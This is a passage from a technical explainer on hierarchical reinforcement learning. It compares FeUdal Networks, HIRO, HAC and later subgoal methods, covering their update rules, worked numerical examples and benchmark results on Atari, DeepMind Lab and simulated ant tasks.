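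3. From the latent state and its memory, the manager computes a vector with as many numbers as the latent state. It then scales the vector to length 1, so the subgoal $g_t$ specifies only a direction.
4. FuN adds up the last $c$ subgoals ($c = 10$ in the experiments), and a learned matrix $\phi$ compresses the sum into a much shorter vector $w_t$ of 16 numbers.
5. From the features and its own memory, the worker computes a matrix $U_t$ with one row of 16 numbers for each primitive action.
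6. Multiplying each row by $w_t$ gives each action a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In symbols, the last three stages are

$$w_t = \phi\left(\sum_{i=t-c}^{t} g_i\right), \qquad \pi_t = \text{softmax}(U_t w_t)$$

Suppose there are two actions and $w_t$ has only two numbers. The worker outputs one row for each action, (2, 0) for "left" and (0, 2) for "right". If $w_t$ is (1, 0), the scores are 2 and 0, and the agent goes left with probability 88%. If $w_t$ is (0, 1), it goes right with the same probability.

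h-DQN keeps a goal until the agent reaches it, but FuN's manager issues a new subgoal at every step. The sum in stage 4 keeps the commands from jumping about, since only one subgoal enters it and one leaves it each time. FuN also has no termination function, so its behaviours can't collapse in the way option-critic's did, by learning to stop after one step.

The matrix $\phi$ has no *bias*, a constant that most network layers add to their output. With a bias, training could shrink the weights on the subgoals to zero and leave $w_t$ at a constant such as (1, 0). The action probabilities would then depend on the screen but not on the subgoal, and FuN would become a flat agent. Without a bias, zero weights make $w_t$ zero, every action scores 0, and the agent acts at random. The worker can therefore do better than chance only if the subgoals influence it. This doesn't guarantee that the subgoals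 carry information, because a manager that always issued the same subgoal would have the same effect as a bias.

### Two learning rules, one measure

Both levels learn from the *cosine similarity* between two vectors:

$$d_{\cos}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose the latent state has two numbers and changes by (3, 4) over ten steps. That change has length 5, so it scores 3/5 = 0.6 against the subgoal (1, 0) and 4/5 = 0.8 against (0, 1). It would score 1 against the subgoal (0.6, 0.8).

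The manager's update is

$$\nabla g_t = A_t\, \nabla_\theta\, d_{\cos}(s_{t+c} - s_t,\ g_t(\theta))$$

where $\theta$ stands for the manager's parameters. The advantage $A_t$ is the return the agent received minus the return the manager had predicted. If the subgoal was (1, 0) and the agent did better than predicted, the update turns the subgoal towards (0.6, 0.8), the direction in which the latent state actually moved. If the update acted directly on the subgoal's angle, an advantage of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1 would turn it by about 9 degrees and raise its score from 0.6 to 0.72. An advantage of −2 would turn it the other way and lower the score to 0.46.

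The worker's intrinsic reward compares recent changes in the latent state with the subgoals that came before them:

$$r^I_t = \frac{d_{\cos}(s_t - s_{t-1},\ g_{t-1}) + \dots + d_{\cos}(s_t - s_{t-c},\ g_{t-c})}{c}$$

For example, suppose $c$ is 2 and both earlier subgoals are (0, 1). The latent state moves from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4). The change over both steps is (3, 4), which scores 0.8. The change over the last step is (0, 4), which scores 1. The worker's reward is the average, 0.9.

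These are *directional subgoals*: each specifies a direction in which the latent state should change rather than a state to reach. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose them because a worker can more reliably shift the latent state in some direction than bring it to an arbitrary point, and because one direction can be useful in many places. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine short of oxygen has to go up, whatever its depth. But because a direction doesn't include a distance, the worker gets the same reward for a change of (0.3, 0.4) as for a change of (3, 4), and it never finishes a subgoal. Klissarov and colleagues note that HIRO kept the idea of a subgoal as a change of state but rewards the lower level according to distance.

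The worker maximizes $R_t + \alpha R^I_t$, where $R_t$ is the extrinsic return, $R^I_t$ is the intrinsic return, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Including the extrinsic return relaxes the 1992 rule of reward hiding.

### Why no gradient passes from worker to manager

In FuN, the worker's policy gradient trains $\phi$ but stops at the subgoals, and the manager learns only from the extrinsic reward, through its own update. Every operation in FuN is differentiable, so the worker's gradient could instead flow back through $w_t$ into the manager and adjust each subgoal to make good actions more likely. Vezhnevets and colleagues reject this because the subgoals would then be ordinary internal signals with no meaning of their own, and nothing would tie them to changes in the latent state.

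The manager's update also treats the latent states $s_t$ and $s_{t+c}$ as fixed when it compares their difference with the subgoal. Otherwise, the manager could learn to represent the game so that every change lined up with its subgoals, whatever the agent did. The layer that produces the latent states still learns through the subgoals, which the manager computes from those states.

### The transition policy gradient

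Feudal agents must assign credit between levels as well as over time. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a bad outcome may be due to a poor subgoal or to a worker that failed to carry it out. The same is true of good outcomes. Suppose the manager tries the subgoal (1, 0), the latent state changes by (3, 4), and the agent does well. An ordinary policy gradient would make the subgoal (1, 0) more likely, although the agent moved in a different direction. FuN's update instead favours the direction of (3, 4), which led to the good result.

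FuN's manager learns from every transition, including those in which the worker disobeys. If the worker disobeys and the result is good, the manager learns to order what the worker did. Dayan and Hinton instead kept a manager from learning from transitions that didn't match its orders.

Vezhnevets and colleagues derive the update by first assuming that each subgoal starts a behaviour that lasts $c$ steps. Let $p(s_{t+c} \mid s_t, g_t)$ be the probability distribution over the latent states in which the behaviour might end. The manager chooses the subgoal with a function $\mu(s_t,\theta)$, and combining the two gives the *transition policy*:

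$$\pi^{TP}(s_{t+c} \mid s_t) = p(s_{t+c} \mid s_t,\ \mu(s_t,\theta))$$

This is a policy in a simplified decision problem, where the agent picks an end state and lands in it. The standard policy gradient theorem therefore gives the gradient of the expected return $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi^{TP}(s_{t+c} \mid s_t)\right]$$

The worker's individual actions no longer appear, but the manager needs a formula for $p$. FuN assumes that the direction of change follows a *von Mises–Fisher distribution*, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions, centred on the subgoal:

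$$p(s_{t+c} \mid s_t, g_t) \propto e^{\,d_{\cos}(s_{t+c}-s_t,\ g_t)}$$

The logarithm of the right-hand side is the cosine similarity. Changing the subgoal only rotates the distribution, so the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is the same for every subgoal and drops out of the gradient. This leaves the advantage multiplied by the gradient of the cosine similarity, which is the manager's update.

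Taken literally, the formula makes the worker $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to move exactly along the subgoal as in exactly the opposite direction. A worker that followed subgoals more closely would have a narrower distribution, but that would only multiply the gradient by a constant.

The assumption is wrong at the start of training, when the worker's moves are unrelated to the subgoals. It becomes more accurate over time because the intrinsic reward rewards the worker for moving in the directions that are likely under the formula. Even a well-trained worker can't go through a wall, however, and the formula has the same spread around the subgoal everywhere. The derivation also treats each subgoal as lasting $c$ steps, although the manager issues a new one at every step. Vezhnevets and colleagues call the update approximate, so the support for it comes mainly from their experiments.

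### A memory whose parts take turns

Both levels use an LSTM, a network that passes an internal state from one step to the next so it can use earlier observations. Training sends the learning signal backwards through these steps, and over many steps the signal tends to fade or grow out of control.

The manager uses a modified LSTM called the *dilated LSTM*. Its memory is divided into ten groups that share the same weights and take turns updating, so one group updates at steps 3, 13, 23 and so on. FuN trains on stretches of 400 steps, but within each group the training signal passes through only 40 updates. The manager still processes every observation because one group updates at every step. FuN pools the last ten outputs, so all the groups influence the current command.

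The manager's horizon is only ten steps. In the Atari experiments, the agent repeats each action for four frames, so those steps cover 40 frames, or about two-thirds of a second of play. The manager's memory and discount factor let it account for longer periods.

### Results on Atari games

The baseline was a flat agent with an ordinary LSTM, the same image network and about the same number of parameters. Both agents learned with A3C. For each method, Vezhnevets and colleagues ran 100 experiments with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, and plotted the average score of the five runs that finished best. This average shows how well a method can do with suitable settings, not how well it typically does, and it favors methods whose results vary widely.

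In Montezuma's Revenge, FuN solved the first room, scoring 400 points, in under 200 million steps. The LSTM agent took over 300 million and stayed at that score until about 900 million. FuN later visited several other rooms and scored up to 2,600 points. h-DQN had reached about 400 points after roughly 4.3 million steps, so the knowledge people gave it may have greatly reduced the experience it needed.

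The two agents in this comparison also had different discount factors, 0.999 for FuN's manager and 0.99 for the LSTM agent. A reward 200 steps away keeps 82% of its weight at 0.999 but 13% at 0.99, so the hierarchy may not account for the whole gap. Vezhnevets and colleagues did search more widely for good LSTM settings on this game than on the others, and reported the best they found. They also acknowledged that flat agents with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states had already made large advances on the game. They saw such bonuses as something to combine with FuN and did not include them in the comparison.

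On ten other games, they tried discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99 for both the manager and the LSTM agent:

| Games | Which agent did best |
|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Amidar, Gravitar | FuN with a manager discount of 0.99, by a wide margin |
| Frostbite | FuN with a manager discount of 0.95, by a factor of 7 |
| Enduro | FuN; every LSTM agent failed completely |
| Hero, Space Invaders | No clear difference |
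| Seaquest, Breakout | LSTM with a discount of 0.95 |
| Alien | LSTM |

In Enduro, a racing game, the player has to accelerate and steer for some time before first scoring by overtaking another car. Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that distant rewards matter little in Seaquest and Breakout, where an agent does better by going for immediate ones. Frostbite fits this account less well. They say it needs both long-term credit assignment and good exploration, yet the better manager was the more short-sighted of the two. Its lead therefore can't come from looking further ahead, though it might come from better exploration.

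The flat agent's performance dropped significantly when Vezhnevets and colleagues extended its training window from 40 steps to 100, so they didn't try the 400 steps that FuN used.

### The comparison with option-critic

Vezhnevets and colleagues also trained FuN on the four games from the option-critic paper. After 200 million steps, it scored about the same as option-critic on Seaquest, twice as much on Ms. Pac-Man, more than three times as much on Zaxxon and more than 20 times as much on Asterix.

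Vezhnevets and colleagues did not run option-critic for their comparison with FuN. They used approximate scores of 8,000 for Asterix and 6,000 for Zaxxon, because Bacon and colleagues had published learning curves without a table of scores. Bacon and colleagues had used the same settings for all four games, whereas Vezhnevets and colleagues searched over settings for FuN. Option-critic was also built on DQN, which is much weaker than the A3C agent behind FuN. The better learning algorithm probably doesn't explain all of FuN's advantage, since Harb and colleagues later built option-critic on A3C and reported scores of no more than about 7,000 on Asterix, but they didn't run a matching search either. Even the published option-critic scores are uncertain, because *Natural Option Critic* (2018) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the Seaquest score. The comparison supports the claim that FuN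 was the better agent on Asterix and Zaxxon, but it can't show that feudal subgoals are better than learned options.

### Memory tasks in DeepMind Lab

DeepMind Lab is a platform for first-person 3D games. Vezhnevets and colleagues used four levels that an agent can master only by remembering what happened earlier in the episode:

- In the *water maze*, the agent searches a circular pool for a hidden platform. After finding it, the agent restarts from a random place, and the platform stays where it was.
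- In the *T-maze*, one of two objects is worth +1 and the other −1. The agent returns to the start after taking either, with the objects unchanged.
- *T-maze+* is the same, except that the lengths of the corridors vary.
- In *non-match*, the agent sees an object in one room and then has to choose the different one of two objects in the next room. The right choice earns 10 points and the wrong one costs 10.

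FuN learned faster than the LSTM agent on all four levels and ended with higher rewards. In the water maze, it first searched in several places. On later attempts it circled the pool at the platform's distance from the centre and always found the platform. The LSTM agent circled at roughly the same distance every time and didn't seem to use its memory.

Klissarov and colleagues cite the Atari and DeepMind Lab results as evidence that feudal methods improve credit assignment. But FuN's manager also has a special memory, a dilated LSTM, and a better memory should help most on these four levels. Vezhnevets and colleagues tested a flat agent with a dilated LSTM, and it generally did worse than both FuN and the ordinary LSTM agent. The memory alone is therefore unlikely to explain FuN's advantage.

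### Removing one part at a time

Vezhnevets and colleagues also changed parts of FuN separately and retrained it:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The worker's gradient trains the manager, with no intrinsic reward | Much worse |
| An ordinary policy gradient trains the manager | Much worse |
| Subgoals specify end states instead of directions | Much worse |
| The worker receives only intrinsic reward | Worse, but better than the three variants above |
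| The manager has an ordinary LSTM | Failed almost completely |
| The manager looks 1 step ahead instead of 10 | Worse, but less so than with the other changes |

The first variant is the most informative because it has the same network as FuN. Its poor results show that FuN's benefit comes from how it trains the two levels, not from its architecture. The second variant draws subgoals from a Gaussian centered on the manager's output and reinforces those that precede good results, so it can credit subgoals the worker didn't follow.

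The fourth variant strictly follows Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding. It was the best of the first four, so a worker can learn a good deal from intrinsic reward alone, but the worker did better when it also received the extrinsic reward. Manenti and Iannelli found the same in their small grid world. The best balance between the two rewards depends on the game. When Vezhnevets and colleagues varied only $\alpha$, the weight on intrinsic reward, scores on Gravitar and Amidar rose as $\alpha$ increased, while on other games the best weight could be lower.

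The ordinary LSTM probably failed more because of training than because of hierarchy. Vezhnevets and colleagues suspect that the learning signal overwhelmed the network. A longer training window had also hurt the flat agent, so a shorter one might have prevented the failure here.

With a one-step horizon, the manager sets directions for only four frames, yet this had a mild effect and hurt performance less than changing the learning rule did. That result is harder to reconcile with the usual case for temporal abstraction. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that a manager can learn useful properties of the environment even at this timescale, and that FuN learns more because its two levels learn in different ways. In Liu and Jing's option-critic experiments, extra options also helped even when each lasted a single step.

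### A small-budget test

In *HERAKLES*, Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) re-implemented FuN as a baseline for Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Its 17 tasks build on one another, so the agent has to build a crafting table before it can make a wooden pickaxe, for example. Because each episode has a different task, they gave FuN's manager an encoding of the task as an extra input. Their own agent, HERAKLES, uses a language model as the higher level and expresses subgoals in words. They also tested a flat agent in which a language model picks the primitive actions.

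| Agent | Collect wood | Make a wooden pickaxe |
|---|---|---|
| FuN | 73% | 11% |
| HERAKLES | 92% | 47% |
| Flat language-model agent | 80% | 75% |

FuN improved faster than HERAKLES at first but made little progress once it had learned the easy tasks. The other two agents started with an advantage, since a pretrained language model already contains information about how wood and pickaxes are related. FuN also had only 250,000 steps, about 0.1% of the nearly 200 million it needed for the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. A3C makes poor use of so few steps because it learns from each stretch of experience once and then discards it.

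## How does HIRO learn from old experience while its lower level changes?

FuN learns from each stretch of experience only once. A replay buffer would let a hierarchical agent reuse experience, but the higher level's records go out of date as the lower level changes. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIRO (hierarchical reinforcement learning with off-policy correction), which keeps a replay buffer for each level and corrects the higher level's records before learning from them.

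### Why old records mislead the higher level

Suppose the higher level gives a robot the subgoal of moving 4 metres forward. Early in training the robot stumbles and covers only 2 metres, and the higher level's buffer records that subgoal and result. Later the robot walks better, and the same subgoal takes it 3 metres. This change in the lower level's behaviour, called non-stationarity, makes the old record wrong.

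The lower level's old records stay valid because they describe what a primitive action did in a given state, which depends only on the environment, and because a fixed formula gives the intrinsic reward.

FuN limits the problem by learning only from recent experience, and h-DQN by training its controller first. HIRO can't rely on its experience being recent, because each of its buffers holds 200,000 records. If the higher level sets a subgoal every ten steps, its buffer goes back two million steps, to a time when the lower level may barely have been able to make the robot walk.

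### Subgoals as changes in the raw state

HIRO's higher level sets a new subgoal every $c$ steps. The subgoal $g_t$ is a desired change in the state, so the lower level should bring the agent close to $s_t + g_t$ within $c$ steps. FuN measures such changes in a learned latent state, whereas HIRO measures them in the environment's raw observations.

Between decisions, a *goal transition rule* keeps the target in the same place:

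$$g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$$

If the agent is at position 0 with the subgoal +4 and moves to position 1, the subgoal becomes +3. The intrinsic reward is the negative of the distance that remains:

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

That step therefore earns −3. Unlike FuN's directional reward, this reward depends on distance, so the lower level has to get close to the target. The lower level receives no extrinsic reward, so HIRO follows Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding.

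Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated *ant*, a four-legged robot with eight motorized joints. A subgoal specifies the position and orientation of the ant's body and the angles of its legs. It can specify a shift of up to 10 units along each horizontal axis, but only half a unit vertically. The lower level can start learning to walk at once, because the distance to a target measures its progress even before the higher level has learned which targets are useful. The design still relies on human knowledge, since people decided that subgoals should cover positions but not velocities and set the range for each number.

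### Training both levels with TD3

Joint torques and subgoals are continuous, so neither level can list its choices and take the one with the highest Q-value, as DQN does. HIRO trains both levels with TD3, an off-policy method for continuous actions. In TD3, an *actor* network $\mu$ outputs one action for each input $x$, and a *critic* network estimates that action's Q-value. The critic learns from the target

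$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i\left(x',\ \mu(x') + \varepsilon\right)$$

where $x'$ is the next input and $\varepsilon$ is a little random noise. The actor learns to output actions that the critic rates highly, so it tends to find actions that the critic overrates. TD3 counters this by training two critics and using the lower of their estimates. The noise makes the target depend on a small neighbourhood of actions, so one badly overrated action matters less. Slowly updated copies of the networks compute the target.

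| | Higher level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Input | State | State and subgoal |
| Output | Subgoal | Joint torques |
| Reward | Sum of the extrinsic rewards over $c$ steps | Negative distance to the target |
| Next input | State $c$ steps later | Next state and updated subgoal |
| Learns | Every 10 steps | Every step |

### Choosing a new subgoal for an old record

When the higher level samples an old record, HIRO keeps the states, actions and rewards but may replace the subgoal. It looks for a subgoal $\tilde g$ that would make the current lower level likely to take the recorded actions. The lower level explores by adding Gaussian noise to its actor's output, so the log-probability of those actions is

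$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i) \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

Here $a_i$ is a recorded action and $\mu(s_i, \tilde g_i)$ is the action the current lower level would take in the same state. The goal transition rule supplies the later subgoals $\tilde g_i$. The best subgoal has the smallest sum of squared differences between these actions.

HIRO doesn't search every possible subgoal. It compares ten candidates:

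- the original subgoal;
- the change that the agent actually achieved, $s_{t+c} - s_t$;
- eight random subgoals from a Gaussian centred on the achieved change, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the allowed range.

For example, suppose an agent moves along a line and $c$ is 2. Under the old subgoal +4, it took two steps of +1, from position 0 to position 2. The current lower level moves the agent half the remaining distance to its subgoal at each step.

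| Candidate subgoal | Current choice at position 0 | Current choice at position 1 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 |

HIRO therefore replaces 4 with 2.5 if 2.5 is among the random candidates. The higher level then learns that the subgoal +2.5 leads from position 0 to position 2. This is nearly right, since the current lower level would reach 1.875. Without the correction, the higher level would learn that +4 leads to position 2, although the current lower level would reach 3.

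The small error that remains comes from scoring the second action at position 1, where the old lower level was. With the subgoal 2.5, the current lower level would be at 1.25 when it takes that action. A subgoal of about 2.67 would bring it to exactly 2, but has a larger squared error of 0.139. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout*, tried to remove this error by predicting the intermediate states with a learned model of the environment. They found no significant benefit, and suspect that the model's errors build up over several steps.

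Nachum and colleagues also tried *importance weighting*, which keeps the old subgoal and multiplies the target by the probability of the recorded actions under the current lower level, divided by their probability under the old one. This is correct on average, but the weight is a product over $c$ steps, so the estimates varied too much to be useful. If each of ten actions is twice as likely as before, the weight is 1,024, and if each is half as likely, about 0.001. Another variant assumed that the lower level roughly achieves the subgoals it is given, much as FuN's transition policy gradient does. Neither worked as well as relabelling in preliminary tests.

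### Results on four ant tasks

Each run lasted 10 million steps. The scores below are for the best policy found in each run, averaged over ten runs:

- In *Ant Gather*, the ant earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 for each bomb it touches. HIRO scored 3.02.
- In *Ant Maze*, it has to reach the far end of a U-shaped corridor. HIRO's success rate was 0.99.
- In *Ant Push*, a movable block stands between the ant and the target. If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block into its own path, so it has to go around and push the block sideways. The success rate was 0.92.
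- In *Ant Fall*, the ant has to push a block into a chasm and walk across it. The success rate was 0.66.

Each step covers a tenth of a second of simulated time, so a million steps equal about 28 hours of movement. HIRO performed well on the navigation tasks after a few million steps.

Maze, Push and Fall are hard for a different reason than the diver's task, where reward is rare. The ant receives the negative of its distance to the target as a reward at every step, but following that signal greedily gets it stuck. In the maze, it starts 16 units from the target but has to go around a bend that is almost 23 units from the target.

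Nachum and colleagues compared HIRO with SNN4HRL and VIME. SNN4HRL first learns a set of varied movements, then trains a higher level to choose among them. VIME is a flat agent with an exploration bonus. SNN4HRL scored 1.92 on Gather and VIME scored 1.42, and both scored almost nothing on the other tasks. VIME matched HIRO on Gather after more than 25 million steps. SNN4HRL and VIME both learn on-policy, so HIRO's advantage over them reflects both its hierarchy and its reuse of experience. Nachum and colleagues also adapted option-critic to continuous actions, but no version worked reasonably well. They think this is because its options have to learn to walk from the task reward alone.

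A flat version of HIRO made almost no progress. This comparison better isolates the effect of the hierarchy, but it doesn't show whether the hierarchy helps by improving exploration or in some other way.

### How much the correction contributes

HIRO did quite well even when Nachum and colleagues trained the higher level on uncorrected records, but the correction made a significant difference on the harder tasks, Push and Fall. Non-stationarity is therefore a problem for HIRO, but it does not always prevent learning.

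Nachum and colleagues also tested another variant, which avoided non-stationarity. They trained the lower level on random subgoals for 2 million steps, then froze it and trained only the higher level. This variant beat HIRO on Gather, where the ant needs similar movements everywhere. They take this as evidence that the correction is imperfect. The frozen lower level also acts without exploration noise, so part of the gain may come from more consistent results. Pre-training hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks because the lower level could no longer adapt to situations the ant met later, such as pushing a block.

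Nachum and colleagues also tried relabelling the lower level's records with random subgoals, so that it could learn about many targets from one step. Learning was faster at first but soon levelled off. They suggest this was because the lower level had to learn to reach almost any conceivable target, including many that the higher level would never set. Dayan and Hinton's lower levels had a similar disadvantage because they practised every command.

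### The comparison with FeUdal Networks

FuN's official code wasn't available, so Nachum and colleagues built three of FuN's main components into HIRO, first separately and then together. For the learned representation, they passed the state through a small neural network and measured subgoals and intrinsic rewards in its output. To imitate the transition policy gradient, they replaced each stored subgoal with a random one close to the achieved change in state. For FuN's directional reward, they used cosine similarity instead of distance.

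| Agent | Gather | Maze | Push | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| With a learned representation | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With a version of the transition policy gradient | 0.41 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| With the directional reward | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| With all three | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learned representation hurt performance the most of the three. Nachum and colleagues argue that raw positions, unlike a learned space, give the lower level a strong learning signal from the start. In a learned space, the same movement can also earn a different reward as the representation changes.

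The table is weaker evidence about FuN, because every row is a modification of HIRO's code that uses HIRO's off-policy learning instead of A3C. Nachum and colleagues left out the dilated LSTM because the tasks don't require memory, and they don't list the worker's share of the extrinsic reward among FuN's main components. FuN had done worse when either was removed.

The tasks also suit raw subgoals. The ant's state is a short list of numbers that already includes its coordinates, so a learned representation would add little. FuN was designed for games where the state is an image, so a subgoal in the raw state would be a desired change in thousands of pixels. The comparison supports using raw positions when they are available, but it doesn't rule out learned subgoal spaces, and later methods have learned some that work.

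### Assuming that the lower level is perfect

Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) dealt with non-stationarity differently in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*. Their system, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), replaces the subgoal in a record with the state that the agent actually reached. They call the result a *hindsight action*. In the example on the line, HAC would record that the subgoal "position 2" led to position 2.

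A perfect lower level would do that, so the record stays valid no matter how the real one changes. HIRO instead estimates what the current lower level would do. Levy and colleagues argue that HIRO's higher level may therefore be unable to learn a meaningful policy until the lower level has settled.

Under HAC's assumption, every hindsight action is a state the agent reached, so the higher level never learns that a very distant subgoal will fail, and its critic may overrate such subgoals. HAC therefore tests some of the subgoals it proposes. During a test, the lower level acts without exploration noise. If it does not reach the subgoal within its limit of $H$ steps, the higher level receives a reward of $-H$.

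The method also requires a reward that doesn't depend on the agent's route, because the route a perfect lower level would have taken is unknown. HAC gives its higher level −1 for each subgoal until the agent reaches the final goal, and 0 when it does. That requirement rules out a task like Ant Gather, where two routes to the same spot may pass different numbers of apples.

Levy and colleagues compared agents with one, two and three levels. Two levels beat one on every task, and three beat two. A two-level HAC agent also clearly outperformed HIRO at balancing a pendulum, reaching with a robot arm and moving an ant to a target. But HAC uses a second kind of hindsight. It copies old records and replaces the goal with a state that the agent reached, so even a failed attempt yields an example of success. HIRO doesn't do this, so the comparison can't separate the effect of replacing goals from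 that of the hindsight actions.

Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the relabelling rule by testing different rules in the same agent on an ant maze. HIRO's and HAC's rules both sped up learning compared with no relabelling, and HIRO's did better. The researchers attribute the difference to HAC's hindsight actions, which use states that an old lower level reached but the current one may not reach when asked. In the example, the current lower level would stop at 1.5 if told to go to position 2. The results come from five runs on one maze, so they don't show which rule is better in general.

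### A value for the original subgoal

In October 2026, Liu and Jing criticized another side effect of HIRO's rule in *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*. When HIRO replaces +4 with +2.5, the critic is trained on +2.5 and gets no direct target for +4. The higher level may still need to evaluate +4, and must then rely on what the network infers from other subgoals. Across the 16 agents they trained with relabelling, only 27.9% of the relabelled inputs kept the original subgoal.

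Their alternative uses the fact that the effect of a primitive action doesn't depend on the subgoal. Let $Q_k(s,g,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ under subgoal $g$, with $k$ steps left before the higher level chooses again. If the episode continues, a recorded step with extrinsic reward $r$ and next state $s'$ gives the target

$$y = \begin{cases} r + V_{k-1}(s', g') & \text{if } k > 1 \\ r + \gamma V_c(s', g_{\text{new}}) & \text{if } k = 1 \end{cases}$$

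Here $g'$ is the subgoal produced by the goal transition rule, $g_{\text{new}}$ is the higher level's next choice, and $V_k(s,g)$ is $Q_k$ evaluated at the action the current lower level would take. The critic needs $k$ as an input because the same subgoal can have a much higher value with nine steps left than with one.

To evaluate the subgoal +4 in the example, the agent can take the recorded step from 0 to 1 and add the estimated value of being at position 1 with the subgoal +3 and one step left. This gives the value of starting with a step of +1, but the current lower level would start with +2, so the agent also needs records of larger steps or must generalize from smaller ones. Intra-option learning uses single steps in a similar way.

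Liu and Jing combine these one-step targets with longer, relabelled ones, which get 95% of the weight. After 10 million steps, their agent succeeded in 32.8% of attempts at Ant Fall, compared with 9.6% for their version of HIRO. Adding the one-step targets raised their agent's success rate by 19.2 percentage points. On Push the scores were 14.0% and 0.0%, but with only five runs, the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. In both tasks, the agents couldn't observe the movable block, so the same action could have different effects in what looked like the same state, which violates an assumption behind the method.

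Relabelling sometimes hurt performance. On a version of Reacher with rare rewards, Liu and Jing's agent succeeded 32.4% of the time with relabelling and 96.1% without it. An agent with neither relabelling nor one-step targets reached 95.4%, so the one-step targets made little difference there. On one maze with rare rewards, adding one-step targets lowered the average success rate from 35.0% to 19.4%, although the results varied widely between runs.

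### Choosing subgoals with predictable results

Correcting old records doesn't stop the higher level from setting poor subgoals. In *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021), HIRO learned quickly in a grid maze with frequent rewards but did much worse on two tasks with rare ones. On Ant Maze, it often set subgoals inside walls. The paper's method, HRAC, learns from past movements which places are within $k$ steps of each other and penalizes the higher level for choosing a subgoal more than $k$ steps away. HRAC learned faster than HIRO on all the ant tasks in the paper and reached better final results.

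A target can be close enough and still be a poor choice. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, July 2026) gives the example of a narrow doorway that the lower level gets through only some of the time, although it could reliably reach a nearby junction. S3 adds a reward for predictable results to HRAC. A neural network uses a mixture of Gaussians to predict where the agent might be $c$ steps after receiving a subgoal. The mixture can represent two distinct outcomes, such as getting through the doorway and getting stuck, without averaging them into one.

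The extra reward depends on how the variance of the predicted positions changes from one subgoal to the next. If the variance falls from 4 to 1 and its weight is 0.1, the higher level receives an extra 0.3. Most of these rewards and penalties cancel over an episode, which is meant to keep them from changing which policy is best. Because the network learns from stored experience, the variance can also include differences between older and newer versions of the lower level. S3 may then steer the higher level away from subgoals whose results are still changing.

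Srivastava and Jerath trained each agent for 5 million steps, with five runs per task. S3 was far ahead on Fall, where a badly placed block can make the task impossible. The differences on Push were small compared with the variation between runs, and on Maze all three agents did about equally well. The table compares their success rates with those from the other two papers that tested HIRO on these tasks:

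| Agent | Tested by | Maze | Push | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | Nachum and colleagues | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| HIRO | Srivastava and Jerath | 79% | 13% | 6% |
| HIRO | Liu and Jing | – | 0% | 10% |
| HRAC | Srivastava and Jerath | 83% | 18% | 0% |
| S3 | Srivastava and Jerath | 83% | 19% | 37% |
| Time-aware bootstrapping | Liu and Jing | – | 14% | 33% |

Both new methods beat the version of HIRO tested alongside them on Fall, but neither came close to HIRO's 2018 results on Push or Fall. Some of the gap may be due to measurement, because Nachum and colleagues reported the best policy from each run, whereas Liu and Jing reported success at the end of training. Srivastava and Jerath also trained for half as long. Liu and Jing say that their HIRO isn't an exact reproduction, and it uses a lower-level discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99. Until someone tests the new methods against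 a version of HIRO that matches the original scores, their advantage on Fall could partly reflect a weak baseline.

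## Where do the gains from hierarchy come from?

In a fully observed Markov problem, some flat policy is always optimal, so a hierarchy can't raise the highest return an agent could earn. Yet HIRO solved ant tasks on which its flat version made almost no progress. The hierarchy must have made learning easier, either by producing better experience or by getting more out of the same experience. In 2019, Nachum, Tang and colleagues tried to tell these apart in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*

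### Four hypotheses

They tested four possible benefits:

| | For training | For exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time scale | Reward reaches early decisions in fewer updates | The agent sticks to a random choice for several steps and gets further |
| More meaningful choices | The value of "move 2 metres north" is easier to learn than the value of a set of joint torques | Trying random positions gives more useful experience than trying random torques |

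A random walk shows why the time scale could matter for exploration. An agent that picks left or right at random for each of 100 steps typically ends up about 10 steps from its start. If it picks a direction at random and keeps it for ten steps before picking again, it typically ends up about 32 steps away.

Nachum, Tang and colleagues tested agents on Maze, Push and two tasks in which the ant has to push a small block to a target. Subgoals were changes in the ant's horizontal position. Each task had five runs of 10 million steps. The hierarchical agents did well, while flat agents made hardly any progress, even with multi-step updates.

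The first test changed the time scale. HIRO normally keeps each subgoal for ten steps and trains its higher level on ten-step stretches, but the two lengths can be set separately. One-step stretches were clearly too short for training on Maze and Push, but much longer ones brought no consistent benefit. For exploration, keeping subgoals for longer tended to help on three tasks and made no difference on Maze. An agent that chose a new subgoal at every step still often did better than the flat agents, so the time scale alone doesn't explain the gap. FuN's performance had also dropped relatively little when its manager's horizon was only one step.

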